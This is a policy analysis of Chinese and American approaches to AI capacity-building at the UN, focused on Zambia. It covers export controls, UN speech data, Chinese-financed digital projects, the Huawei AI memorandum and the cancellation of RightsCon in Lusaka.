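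The bureau's stated reason is that China could use the computing power to train models to develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. The concern is serious because a chip that can train a medical model can also train one that finds flaws in software.

The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Zambia would have been in the second tier, with India and most of the world. The US government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. China's complaint that Washington is holding back developing countries in general applies much better to that rule than to the current ones, which are aimed mainly at China.

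The controls may also have shaped what China offers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UN's Scientific Panel that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. With so much less computing power and strong demand at home, China has few advanced chips to give away. Sharing courses and open models takes hardly any, because users run the models on their own hardware.

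### What else China may want

Capacity-building gives China a popular cause to use in opposing the controls. In 2024, Ambassador Fu used resolution 78/311 to argue against a proposed American investment rule and also warned that the rule would divide the world over AI standards, ABC News reported. Some Chinese initiatives also look timed as retaliation. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened the chip controls, although officials must have started drafting it much earlier.

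China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before the start of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, quoted a consultant, George Chen, who saw WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, but the order of events gives reason to doubt that.

China also gains standing among developing countries, whose votes matter to it on issues unrelated to AI. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and most of the African members opposed the debate. A few workshops would be a cheap way to maintain that goodwill, though there is no good evidence that they change votes.

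China also promotes capacity-building to help its companies sell technology. *Framing AI at the UN*, the policy brief from the University of Lodz, describes the recipients of Chinese training and infrastructure as future markets for Chinese technology. Companies showed their products at the October 2025 workshop in Shanghai and lectured on the science ministry's course in 2026. Alibaba earns no licence fee when the health ministry downloads one of its open models, but it may later rent the ministry the computers to run it.

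China can have several of these motives at once, as most countries do in their aid programmes, but some evidence would help show which matter most. If China mainly wants votes, it would probably give more workshop places to governments whose votes are in doubt, which a researcher could check by comparing attendance lists with UN voting records. If it mainly wants sales, countries that send officials to workshops would probably later buy more from Chinese suppliers than similar countries that don't. If the chip controls are the main reason, China would probably lose interest in capacity-building once Washington relaxes them.

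A large Chinese pledge to the proposed UN fund would be the best sign that China values equal access to AI as an end in itself, because recipients could spend the money on American or European products and the UN would get much of the credit.

The evidence so far suggests that China has motives besides principle. Xi complained in July 2026 about "overstretching" national security in AI, but three months later China proposed its own export controls on AI technologies. China and the United States evidently both put their own security first when it conflicts with open access. China's programme of meetings, small workshops and company presentations is visible and cheap, which fits a desire for standing and sales quite well. Xi's promise to give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning tool suggests a desire for standing more than sales, at least if China doesn't charge for it.

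### What 794 speeches show

The Lodz researchers studied how China talks about AI, which is easier to measure than its motives. They collected 794 speeches in Chinese that China's diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, and coded passages under seven headings: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security and the military, and hegemony and the West. They then counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as each of the other six topics. A paragraph saying that AI could help poor countries grow and that the UN should govern it would count as one link between AI and development and one between AI and governance.

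The study found 412 links, of which 165 (40 percent) were to development and only seven (1.7 percent) were to hegemony and the West. Chinese diplomats talk about development very often, so the 40 percent is less striking than it looks. The second column below, calculated from the study's totals, gives each theme's share of all coded passages not about AI. The last column divides the third by the second.

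| Theme | Share of passages not about AI | Share of links with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.0% | 40.0% | 1.2 |
| Governance | 7.9% | 29.4% | 3.7 |
| Economy | 7.6% | 7.0% | 0.9 |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0.6 |
| Security and the military | 23.7% | 13.1% | 0.6 |
| Society | 23.9% | 8.7% | 0.4 |

China's speeches mention development alongside AI only slightly more often than one would expect from how often they mention it overall, but they mention governance alongside AI almost four times as often as expected. China's speeches on AI are therefore distinctive for their attention to who makes the rules, which fits Fu's insistence on a central role for the UN.

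Seven links to hegemony are too few to support much on their own. But the researchers also tried adding references to the United States to that heading, which raised its share of all passages to 7.6 percent and its links with AI only from seven to eight. If Chinese diplomats brought the United States into AI as often as into everything else, there would have been about 30. (The brief gives several different totals for the narrower heading, so these figures are approximate.)

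This doesn't mean that China leaves its rivalry with the United States out of AI. Fu's attack on "small circles" in December 2024 was plainly about Washington and its allies, but someone coding the speech for direct references to the West could miss it. The brief quotes that speech as criticism of the West but concludes that China keeps AI out of great-power rivalry. Both can be true if Chinese diplomats criticise American policy without naming the United States.

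The brief also claims that China avoids talking about surveillance and data governance. None of the seven headings covers these subjects, so the claim rests on the researchers' reading of the speeches rather than their counts. All the speeches they quote date from 2024. The claim is plausible for surveillance inside China, which Chinese diplomats have little reason to bring up, but it is too strong for data, since Fu mentioned data fraud in the December speech and China's action plan offers help with data infrastructure. Searching the 794 speeches for the relevant Chinese words would be a simple test. Comparing them with other countries' speeches would also help, since few diplomats volunteer their own government's weak points.

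The researchers say China's language about fairness and inclusiveness is deliberately vague. The vagueness helps China attract support without accepting obligations, but most governments' UN texts are vague, and it's impossible to tell from speeches alone whether China's vagueness is a strategy.

### The United States turns against UN governance of AI

In 2024 the United States treated AI capacity-building as an area of agreement with China. It co-sponsored resolution 78/311 with China, and in July it started its own UN group of friends on AI with Morocco, which was open to all member states, according to Barlaman Today (2024). American diplomats still attended the first meeting of China and Zambia's group, as Zhang reported. That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken cited the resolution at the Security Council and promised to help close the digital divide.

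Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The China Association for Science and Technology listed France, Russia, Brazil and other countries as attending the group's event that May, but did not list the United States. The list was incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence that the United States did not attend.

The change was not immediate. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, after what Rahimi-Midani (2025) described in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* as months of difficult negotiations. The United States did not object, though it was clearly willing to oppose a text alone. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable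 Representation*.

A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the 40 people nominated to the Scientific Panel and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay, one of the few countries that recognise Taiwan instead of Beijing, voted with it. America's European allies supported the panel.

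The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The delegate said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. At the same meeting, China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

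Kratsios gave a fuller explanation at a summit in New Delhi that month. He argued that AI governance "must be local", because countries have different needs, and that central control could become tyrannical (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also said that a focus on speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy".

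The UN's AI panel and dialogue have much less power than the objection to central control implies. The panel summarises research, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies in their first report. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can bind a government. Resolution 78/311 contains no binding rules either, so a country could reject global governance of AI and still support helping other countries with training and data.

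Washington has a better argument about Chinese influence. According to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They have indeed proposed such standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. But the United States makes it easier for them to shape the standards when it stays away from meetings or sends junior staff.

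The United States still takes part in some international discussions of AI. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure. The United States also sent a White House adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue in July.

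### The American AI exports programme

The United States' main offer to other countries is to sell them American AI. Trump's executive order of July 2025 aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" (Federal Register, 2025). It created the American AI Exports Program. Officials now call this the American SI Exports Program because a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government documents.

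Groups of companies apply with a package that covers five layers: computing hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care. The government then promotes the chosen packages abroad. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2026), a group can't offer open-weight models from Chinese developers or include members, subcontractors or local partners from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China. A foreign company can lead on hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country.

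The government received 78 applications for its AI export program, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, called the competition with China "a race America has to win". In November 2026 the department chose the first 33 groups. They get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority when officials refer projects for federal finance, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for a single deal without offering all five layers.

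The health ministry could in principle get its computing, model, security and diagnostic tool from one supplier group. Kratsios acknowledged in New Delhi that developing countries lack money and technical skills, and announced new AI programmes at several American lending and aid agencies. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help install AI tools in public services. These programmes are forms of capacity-building, but they are meant for countries that import American technology.

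The programme would exclude a package built on Alibaba's Qwen, even if Qwen handled Bemba best. The ministry could still run Qwen on American chips rented outside the programme.

Poor countries may also struggle to get suppliers' attention. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned the administration against simply approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Those deals are likely to be with rich buyers rather than countries like Zambia, whose economy produces somewhat under $30 billion a year. In November the United States agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

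China gives away models and short courses but has promised little money or computing power. The United States has better chips and several agencies that can lend, but countries have to buy American technology to benefit, and the packages exclude Chinese technology. Kratsios told the Delhi audience that buyers would own the infrastructure that American companies built. In practice, that will depend on each contract, and especially on whether the buyer can keep the system running without the seller.

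### How other governments see the choice

Most governments have avoided choosing between China and the United States. The European Union backs the UN's work on AI and wants the Scientific Panel to be free of outside pressure. In Geneva its representative, Roberto Viola, warned against a "race to the bottom" and described plans for a "sovereign AI ecosystem" in Europe, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica. Europe therefore sides with most of the world on UN governance and with Washington on supply chains, while trying to depend less on both powers.

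Developing countries want a larger say in how AI is governed. In February, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. It asked for international frameworks that guarantee these countries a fair role, and regretted that the United States had called a vote. Capacity-building is also popular with governments. The consultations before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. China has picked a subject that governments care about, though they may not want China to lead on it.

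Several countries work with both China and the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the agreement to found WAICO in July. Costa Rica's ambassador spoke at the Chinese and Zambian group's event in 2025, and the country joined Pax Silica in 2026. El Salvador also joined that year, while it was co-chairing the UN dialogue that Washington had called an overreach.

Governments risk little by signing up to both sides, partly because the Pax Silica declaration is not binding. Staying neutral is harder when they buy equipment. A government that chooses an American package can't have a Chinese-owned local company install it, and one that lets Chinese developers rent restricted chips in its data centres could face American import restrictions or lose access to new chips.

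## What does Zambia gain, and what does it risk?

Neither China nor Zambia seems to have said publicly why Zambia became co-chair. Zambia's Permanent Mission to the UN mentions the role without explaining it. The China Association for Science and Technology says only that the two countries launched the group jointly and that China was responding to the needs of developing countries.

China most likely chose Zambia as a partner because Ambassador Milambo already knew the diplomats who dealt with digital questions. In 2024 Milambo and Sweden's ambassador, Anna-Karin Eneström, led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. They met African data experts in Ethiopia that May, according to *Global Digital Compact Co-facilitators attend Data Deep-Dive in Addis Ababa*, from Zambia's Permanent Mission to the UN. The Assembly adopted the Compact three days before China and Zambia hosted their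 high-level meeting on AI.

Zambia is also one of the least developed countries, and a group led by China alone would have looked much more like a Chinese project. In return, Zambia gets a platform. Its foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, said the country was using its role in the Compact talks to have the needs of the Global South represented, according to tioz.news' *Zambia Champions Digital Inclusion at UN Global Digital Compact Talks*. Co-chairing the AI group serves the same purpose and requires little of Zambia. The larger gains and risks are at home, where Chinese companies have built much of the country's digital infrastructure.

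### What Zambia's AI strategy seeks

Zambia launched its first national AI strategy in November 2024, a few weeks before the group first met. The Ministry of Technology and Science led the work, with technical help from the Tony Blair Institute and contributions from Finland and the American aid agency USAID, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*. None of these helpers was Chinese, so there is little reason to think Beijing shaped the strategy.

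The government wants to use AI in health care, farming, education, mining, climate policy and public services. It also hopes to attract companies that develop AI for poorer countries. *Zambia's National AI Strategy*, a summary by the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, lists six areas: regulation, skills, infrastructure and data, research, use in industry, and international partnerships. The plans include AI lessons from primary school onwards, high-performance computing centres and national data repositories. AI-assisted diagnosis is among the priorities, so the health ministry's tool would fit the strategy well.

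Under a very short timetable, the government was to set up new governing bodies and launch pilot projects in the first 100 days, work on regulation and AI literacy in the first year, and expand AI across the economy in the second. The Global Center on AI Governance called these goals too ambitious for the time available, because reliable power and internet access alone would take much longer. That criticism looks right, since only about a third of people in Zambia are online.

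Zambia's AI strategy expires at the end of 2026. In June, Zambian officials and outside experts met in Lusaka for two days to begin assessing the country's readiness for AI, using a method from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The results are meant to guide the next strategy. Abdul Lamin, a regional head at UNESCO, warned that having a strategy does not mean institutions are ready to carry it out, according to Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026).

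The proposed National AI Council illustrates the problem. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, described the council as overseeing the strategy. But the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Zambia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's justice system, still called it "proposed" in July 2026.

Zambia had no law specifically on AI by then either. The cabinet agreed in principle in April 2025 to replace the Data Protection Act of 2021 with a law that also covers AI, but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

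Section 62 of the existing Act gives people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, unless certain safeguards apply. Section 62 would probably apply if the health ministry's tool sent patients home by itself, but probably not if the tool only advised a nurse, who then decided what to do. However, the Global Center on AI Governance doubts that the government could make AI developers comply when it has struggled to enforce the Act so far.

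### Nearly a billion dollars in loans

Chinese lenders committed about $9.52 billion to Zambia in 82 loans between 2000 and 2024, according to Boston University data cited in *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li, 2026). Ten of the loans, worth $961.9 million, were for information and communication technology. Lenders committed more than three-quarters of that technology money during Edgar Lungu's presidency, from 2015 to 2021. Zambia never received all of the money that lenders committed.

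| Project | Chinese company | Reported value | What it involved | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe City | ZTE | About $250 million | Police cameras, command centres and radio network | In operation |
| Smart Zambia, phase I | Huawei | Over $65 million | National data centre and training centre | None reported |
| Smart Zambia, phase II | Huawei | $333.2 million | Broadband, online government services and customs system | Zambia cancelled the unspent part of the loan in 2022 |
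| Digital television | StarTimes | $273 million | Transmission network, studios and receivers | Later phases halted; Zambia sought new terms in 2023 |

The loans paid for the data centre and cables that Zambia needed to put government services online, which few other lenders were offering to finance. But they contributed to the debts on which Zambia defaulted in 2020. The Export-Import Bank of China, which financed both Smart Zambia and the television project, normally requires borrowers to use Chinese contractors, which makes it harder for them to find a cheaper supplier.

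### Where Zambian officials bargained, and where they lost

Hangwei Li, a researcher at a German development institute, interviewed Zambian officials and Chinese and Zambian people working in the digital sector during several visits to Lusaka. Most interviewees are unnamed, and the study focuses on Smart Zambia and the television project. It is still the best evidence of how Zambia deals with Chinese suppliers, because it describes what officials did as well as what their governments announced.

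Under Lungu, officials had little say in whether to go ahead with Smart Zambia. The government asked its procurement authority to approve the contract only after signing it. The contract had no clear dates for delivery or installation. Some officials thought Huawei's prices were inflated but did not formally object, because the president wanted the project. Several interviewees also alleged that senior ministers stood to receive commissions, though Li does not claim to have proved this.

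As an example of an inflated price, the officials cited an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users, or about $208 each. A finance ministry official believed that Zamtel, the state telephone company, could have done the work for much less.

A basic commercial email account costs around $6 a month, so $208 would buy almost three years of service. The system could still have been good value if the price included servers and a decade of support, but without them it could have been very poor value. A competitive tender would have helped the government judge this, but it had already chosen the supplier before its procurement authority could review the deal.

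Officials had more influence once the projects were under way. Surveillance equipment planned under Smart Zambia never spread beyond a few pilot areas, and Li lists deliberate delay among the officials' tactics.

They were much less subtle with TopStar, the company that StarTimes and Zambia's state broadcaster set up to run the television network. In 2019 Zambia deported TopStar's Chinese chief executive, officially for abusing staff and government officials. Li's interviewees said the main reason was that the executive had been too assertive towards the Zambian side. The authorities also ended the visas of ten other Chinese employees.

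Deporting an executive is a crude way to settle a business dispute and could frighten off other investors. But it shows that Zambia had some power over a partner that had brought most of the money and technology.

President Hakainde Hichilema, who took office in August 2021, gave officials more room to review the deals. Finance ministry staff and other civil servants advised whether to continue them, and the government cancelled the unspent part of the loan for Smart Zambia's second phase. In October 2023 a delegation went to Beijing to reopen the television deal. It asked for relief on $590,000 owed from the first phase and $12.5 million from the later ones. StarTimes agreed to consider writing off the debt and promised to finish the remaining work within 13 months of a final agreement.

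It's hard to say how much of this was due to skilled bargaining. Zambia had defaulted, so the government needed to cut its borrowing whatever its officials thought of Huawei's prices. Li finds that officials' advice had influence when it agreed with the president's plans for the debt and foreign policy. Cancelling the loan was still a hard choice, because China was a major creditor and Zambia needed its cooperation to restructure the debt.

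Hichilema's government also lost many of the people who understood the contracts. By one estimate, it had removed more than 300 civil servants by 2024, including 76 directors. New officials told Li that they knew little about the projects' history and had inherited poor records.

If the health ministry replaced its procurement staff after every election, it would keep having to relearn which contract terms had caused trouble. This would seriously weaken it in negotiations with a supplier that has worked in Zambia for 20 years and remembers what it promised and charged last time. Institutional memory is a kind of capacity that no workshop in China can supply.

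A Zambian ministry could use competition among Chinese companies to get a lower price. Li reports in *The China Question in Zambia's Digital Development* that Huawei, ZTE and StarTimes have at times lobbied ministries to reopen one another's contracts. Getting a lower price this way would be harder once a system is running, because moving data and retraining staff can cost more than a rival's discount would save.

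### Safe City

Zambia awarded the Safe City contract to ZTE in 2013, before Lungu became president. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, Chinese bank loans paid for much of the system. It has a national command centre at a police camp in Lusaka, 11 regional centres and 36 communication towers. The police, the prison service, the immigration department, the drug enforcement commission and the anti-terrorism centre can all use it.

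The system reportedly includes thousands of cameras with software that recognises faces and number plates. It is more certain that Zambia has the cameras than the software. The Oxford researchers, who describe similar packages elsewhere in Africa, also use the word "reportedly". They found no specialised independent body overseeing the system's use of AI.

Cameras can help the police find a stolen car or a missing child, but also identify people at an opposition rally. Government critics have reason to worry about this. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the authorities have used two cyber laws passed in April 2025 to restrict online expression and arrest political opponents. There is no evidence that they used Safe City's cameras in those arrests, but without an independent body that can inspect searches of the system, Zambians would have little chance of finding out if they had.

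Li found that Hichilema's officials regarded plans to expand surveillance in Lusaka as politically risky and financially questionable. The officials may have slowed the expansion, but the existing system kept running.

### The Huawei memorandum

In May 2026, the same month as the UN meeting, Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute signed a memorandum of understanding at a technology congress in Lusaka. The institute is the government's digital services agency and shares its name with the loan project. The plan is to put AI-powered services into all 25 ministries, which would include the health ministry.

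Reports differ on whether the two sides agreed in the memorandum to invest in its largest item, a national AI data centre, or to study its feasibility. The institute's head, Percy Chinyama, listed a joint feasibility study, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026). But Lusaka Times' *Govt. launches 2026 Zambia Mobile Congress* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to invest in the centre together. Vice-President Mutale Nalumango also spoke of co-investment in a local facility, according to Zambia Monitor's *Zambia targets digital hub status as govt signs AI partnership with Huawei* (2026).

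Both versions could be true if the investment depends on the study. A memorandum of understanding usually records intentions rather than binding promises, and none of these reports gives a price, a site or an opening date. It is therefore safer to treat the data centre as a proposal.

Huawei also pledged to train 5,000 Zambian technology professionals by 2028 through its ICT academy, while Xi's 5,000 places are shared among all developing countries. If Huawei meets its target, Zambia alone will have far more trainees than the UN group's three workshops had in total.

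The target may not be entirely new. Zambia's digital strategy for 2023 to 2027 already included training 5,000 professionals in AI and other emerging technologies, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Huawei may have agreed to carry out an existing plan, which would still be useful if the government lacked the money for it.

The value of the training will depend on what it covers. An engineer who learns to design a network or adapt an open-weight model can work with any supplier, but one who learns mostly to configure Huawei's products will have skills that employers need only as long as they buy from Huawei.

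On 2 November Huawei and the institute began a programme for officials and technical experts in Lusaka. The subjects include large language models, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, according to Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026). In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and gives them to a model before the model answers. The health ministry could use this technique to have its tool consult Zambian treatment guidelines, which is often cheaper than retraining a model. The programme includes practical sessions, so it seems closer to what a ministry needs than the talks and site visits China has offered visiting officials.

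The programme also covers AI data centres, which creates a conflict of interest. Huawei would be teaching officials about data centres while it and their government study whether Zambia should build one, and Huawei would be the obvious supplier. It is fine for Huawei to teach the course, since it knows the subject well, but the government should pay someone else to check the feasibility study.

### Zambia's own warnings about dependence

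At the congress where the government signed the memorandum, its chief technology officer, Kasali Musenge, gave one of the clearest warnings about relying on Huawei. "Dependence on external technical expertise is a form of digital sovereignty risk," Musenge said. According to ITWeb Africa, Musenge wanted the government to reduce the risk "deliberately and urgently" and said every AI system in government must protect the country's control of its data.

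Supporters of the data centre also appeal to sovereignty. It would keep critical data inside Zambia, according to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*. Zambian courts would then have clearer authority over the data, and a broken undersea cable would not cut the ministry off from its patients' records.

But keeping data in Lusaka does not by itself give Zambia control of it. If only Huawei's engineers can repair the machines, install updates or change the passwords, Zambia depends on them as much as it would on the operator of a data centre abroad. Chinyama said that Huawei's cloud and AI systems would be integrated into the government's own, which would make the company harder to replace.

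Zambia could reduce the risk through a contract that gives its own staff control of the administrator accounts and encryption keys, and requires Huawei to hand over all data in a standard format if the government changes suppliers. These terms are not unusual, but someone on the Zambian side has to know to ask for them and check later that they work. Musenge's point about expertise is therefore at least as important as the location of the building.

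In August, Zambia and China held talks on infrastructure, skills and AI applications suited to local needs. Senior Zambian officials set conditions on sovereignty (Whitehead, 2026, *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*). At a seminar on China–Zambia AI cooperation, probably part of the same talks, Chinese speakers proposed adapting AI to Zambia and helping its universities teach the subject (Zambia Monitor, *China reaffirms support for Zambia’s digital transformation*).

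The proposal about universities soon led to a Confucius Institute specialising in AI, which opened on 26 October at Mulungushi University in Zambia's Central Province. Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026) reports the opening and describes the institute as the first of its kind in Africa. China supports Confucius Institutes at foreign universities mainly to teach Chinese language and culture. The article quotes praise from an association of Zambians who had studied in China, but gives no details of the courses, teachers or budget.

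How many engineers the new institute trains depends on how it divides its time between teaching AI and Chinese, and on whether students can practise on powerful enough computers.

### Other partners

Zambia also has support from outside China. The World Bank is lending $100 million for the Digital Zambia Acceleration Project, which is to lay 2,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, connect 500 government institutions and issue four million digital identity documents by 2031. This project may matter more to the health ministry than the AI data centre, because the ministry first needs to get its clinics online.

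In February 2026 the technology minister, Felix Mutati, discussed technology and innovation with a Finnish minister, according to TechAfrica News' *Zambia and Finland Strengthen Collaboration on Technology, Innovation, and Digital Transformation* (2026). Mutati has also discussed a proposed joint fund with South Africa to pay for work on AI, mining research and industrial development, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia, SA strengthen innovation ties*. South Africa has its own mines and mining engineers, so it may understand Zambia's needs better than a more distant supplier.

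Having several partners protects Zambia when one of them leaves. The Trump administration shut down USAID in 2025, less than a year after the agency contributed to Zambia's AI strategy. But these partners do different things. If the government's own systems depended on Huawei, Finland's advice or the World Bank's cables could not easily replace it. Brilliant Habeenzu, the permanent secretary of Zambia's technology ministry, confirmed to 丁 (2026), in *中国倡议、多国参与！赞比亚科技部常务秘书谈AI全球共建共享*, that Zambia also signed WAICO's founding agreement.

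### How Zambia halted RightsCon

While its diplomats were preparing for the meeting in New York, Zambia was due to host RightsCon, a large yearly conference on human rights and technology, in Lusaka from 5 to 8 May. More than 2,600 people were due to attend in person and 1,100 online. The government stopped the conference a week before its opening date. The organisers blame Chinese pressure over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, but Zambia gave other reasons.

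The government had supported the event until late April. Access Now, the digital-rights organisation that runs RightsCon, first visited Zambia in 2024 and later signed an agreement with the Ministry of Technology and Science, which also leads the AI strategy. On 3 March 2026 the ministry welcomed the conference as consistent with Zambia's development plans. The government endorsed it in a press release on 26 April.

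According to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), the ministry telephoned on 27 April to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because people from Taiwanese civil society planned to attend. Soon afterwards, Access Now heard that immigration officers were telling arriving participants that the conference was off.

The next day, a senior ministry official told the organisers informally that RightsCon would be cancelled or postponed, but did not clearly explain who had decided this or why. The official then asked for the programme and the list of participants. State media announced a postponement at 9:33 that evening, before the government had formally told the organisers.

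On 29 April the ministry invited Access Now to a meeting, delayed it and never rescheduled it. The organisers went anyway and delivered a letter. That day the ministry sent them its first official written explanation over WhatsApp. The ministry wrote that the government needed more information about the conference's themes to make sure they matched Zambia's "national values" and the public interest.

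Access Now says it learned the real conditions informally from several sources. It would have to tone down certain subjects and exclude some at-risk participants, including Taiwanese participants, even from taking part online. It refused and told participants not to travel. A conference with more than 500 sessions could not simply move to another month, so the postponement was in effect a cancellation.

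Zambia's public explanations were vague and changed within days. The technology minister first said that some speakers were still awaiting "administrative and security clearances", according to Human Rights Watch, and the government then said more disclosure was needed. Neither statement mentioned China or Taiwan. Access Now says it had briefed officials throughout on the programme and who was coming, so it is unclear what more they needed to know in the final week.

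Human Rights Watch asked the Zambian government and the Chinese embassy in Lusaka for comment and received no immediate response. The Chinese embassy in Washington apparently did not immediately reply either, according to Channel Africa's *Major human rights conference canceled after Chinese pressure on Zambia* (2026).

### How strong is the evidence of Chinese pressure?

The claim that Chinese diplomats intervened rests mainly on Zambian officials whom Access Now has not named. RightsCon's director, Nikki Gladstone, said a Zambian official had told her about the pressure, according to Lokmat Times' *Beijing accused of "transnational repression" as global rights summit in Zambia collapses*. Gladstone also said other sources, also unnamed, had told the organisers that China wanted them to tone down sessions that were critical of Beijing or about Taiwan.

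Human Rights Watch heard a similar account from an activist on the organising committee in Lusaka and cited a Zambian news outlet's report that officials were uncomfortable about the Taiwanese delegates. These accounts may not independently confirm the pressure, because the activist could have learned of it from the same phone call. Human Rights Watch said it could not verify that China was involved.

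An official might also blame China to avoid admitting the government's own reasons, of which there were several. Zambia was to hold a general election in August, and the Zambian academic Sishuwa Sishuwa told Human Rights Watch that the authorities may have feared scrutiny of their treatment of critics just before the campaign. Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision* also argues that domestic politics may have contributed. In November, Li, who had studied the digital projects, returned to the question in *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (2026) and considered both Chinese and domestic pressure.

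Domestic politics can't easily explain the timing, however. The government had long known the election date and what sort of people attend RightsCon, yet it endorsed the conference on 26 April and began to back out the next day. A new objection from an important creditor would explain such a sudden change.

Taiwan was also an unusually sensitive subject that week. China had just blocked President Lai Ching-te's planned visit to Eswatini, Taiwan's only diplomatic partner in Africa, by pressing three countries to keep his aircraft out of their airspace. Lai reached Eswatini by another route on 2 May, according to Lingua Sinica's *China’s Long Arm in Lusaka*.

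The venue may have made the matter more awkward. China reportedly paid $60 million to refurbish the Mulungushi conference centre, which Zambian officials described at the time as a gift with "no strings attached". Later in May the government signed its memorandum with Huawei in the same building.

Chinese pressure is therefore the best explanation of the timing, though it is unproven. The Zambian government's own interest in avoiding criticism may have made it more willing to give in. The informal conditions would fit both factors, since they covered the subjects of discussion as well as the Taiwanese guests.

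Taiwan's foreign ministry accused Beijing of "transnational repression", the Taipei Times (2026) reported, and Access Now also used the term. The American rights organisation Freedom House disagreed in *Canceling RightsCon is not Transnational Repression* (2026), saying that the cancellation did not meet the definition but served some of the same ends by discouraging free expression and bullying activists.

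RightsCon was due to open on the same day as China and Zambia's UN meeting, but the shared date does not link the two events. The meeting was timed to the STI Forum, which opened the next day, and RightsCon takes more than a year to plan. There is no evidence that anyone stopped the conference because of the meeting, or that Milambo played any part in the decision.

Without RightsCon, Zambia did lose a chance to build AI expertise, which the meeting's speakers were promising to help it do. RightsCon's sessions were to cover AI governance, and Human Rights Watch's staff had planned to discuss exports of surveillance technology, which is relevant to Zambia because of Safe City. Zambian lawyers, journalists and officials could have questioned specialists from around the world without paying for a flight. In July RightsCon (2026) announced a 24-hour online summit and other events to replace the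 conference, but only the minority of Zambians who are online could take part.

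## What followed the meeting, and where does it leave the UN?

On 5 May, Fu asked the group to support the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both produced their first results within about two months. In July, however, China also gathered signatures for its own organisation, WAICO, which has many of the same aims.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The panel's 40 members began three-year terms on 12 February 2026. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States demanded a vote on the list of members and lost by 117 to 2. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not take part.

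Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, the United Nations reported. Britain raised the question of independence more generally and asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

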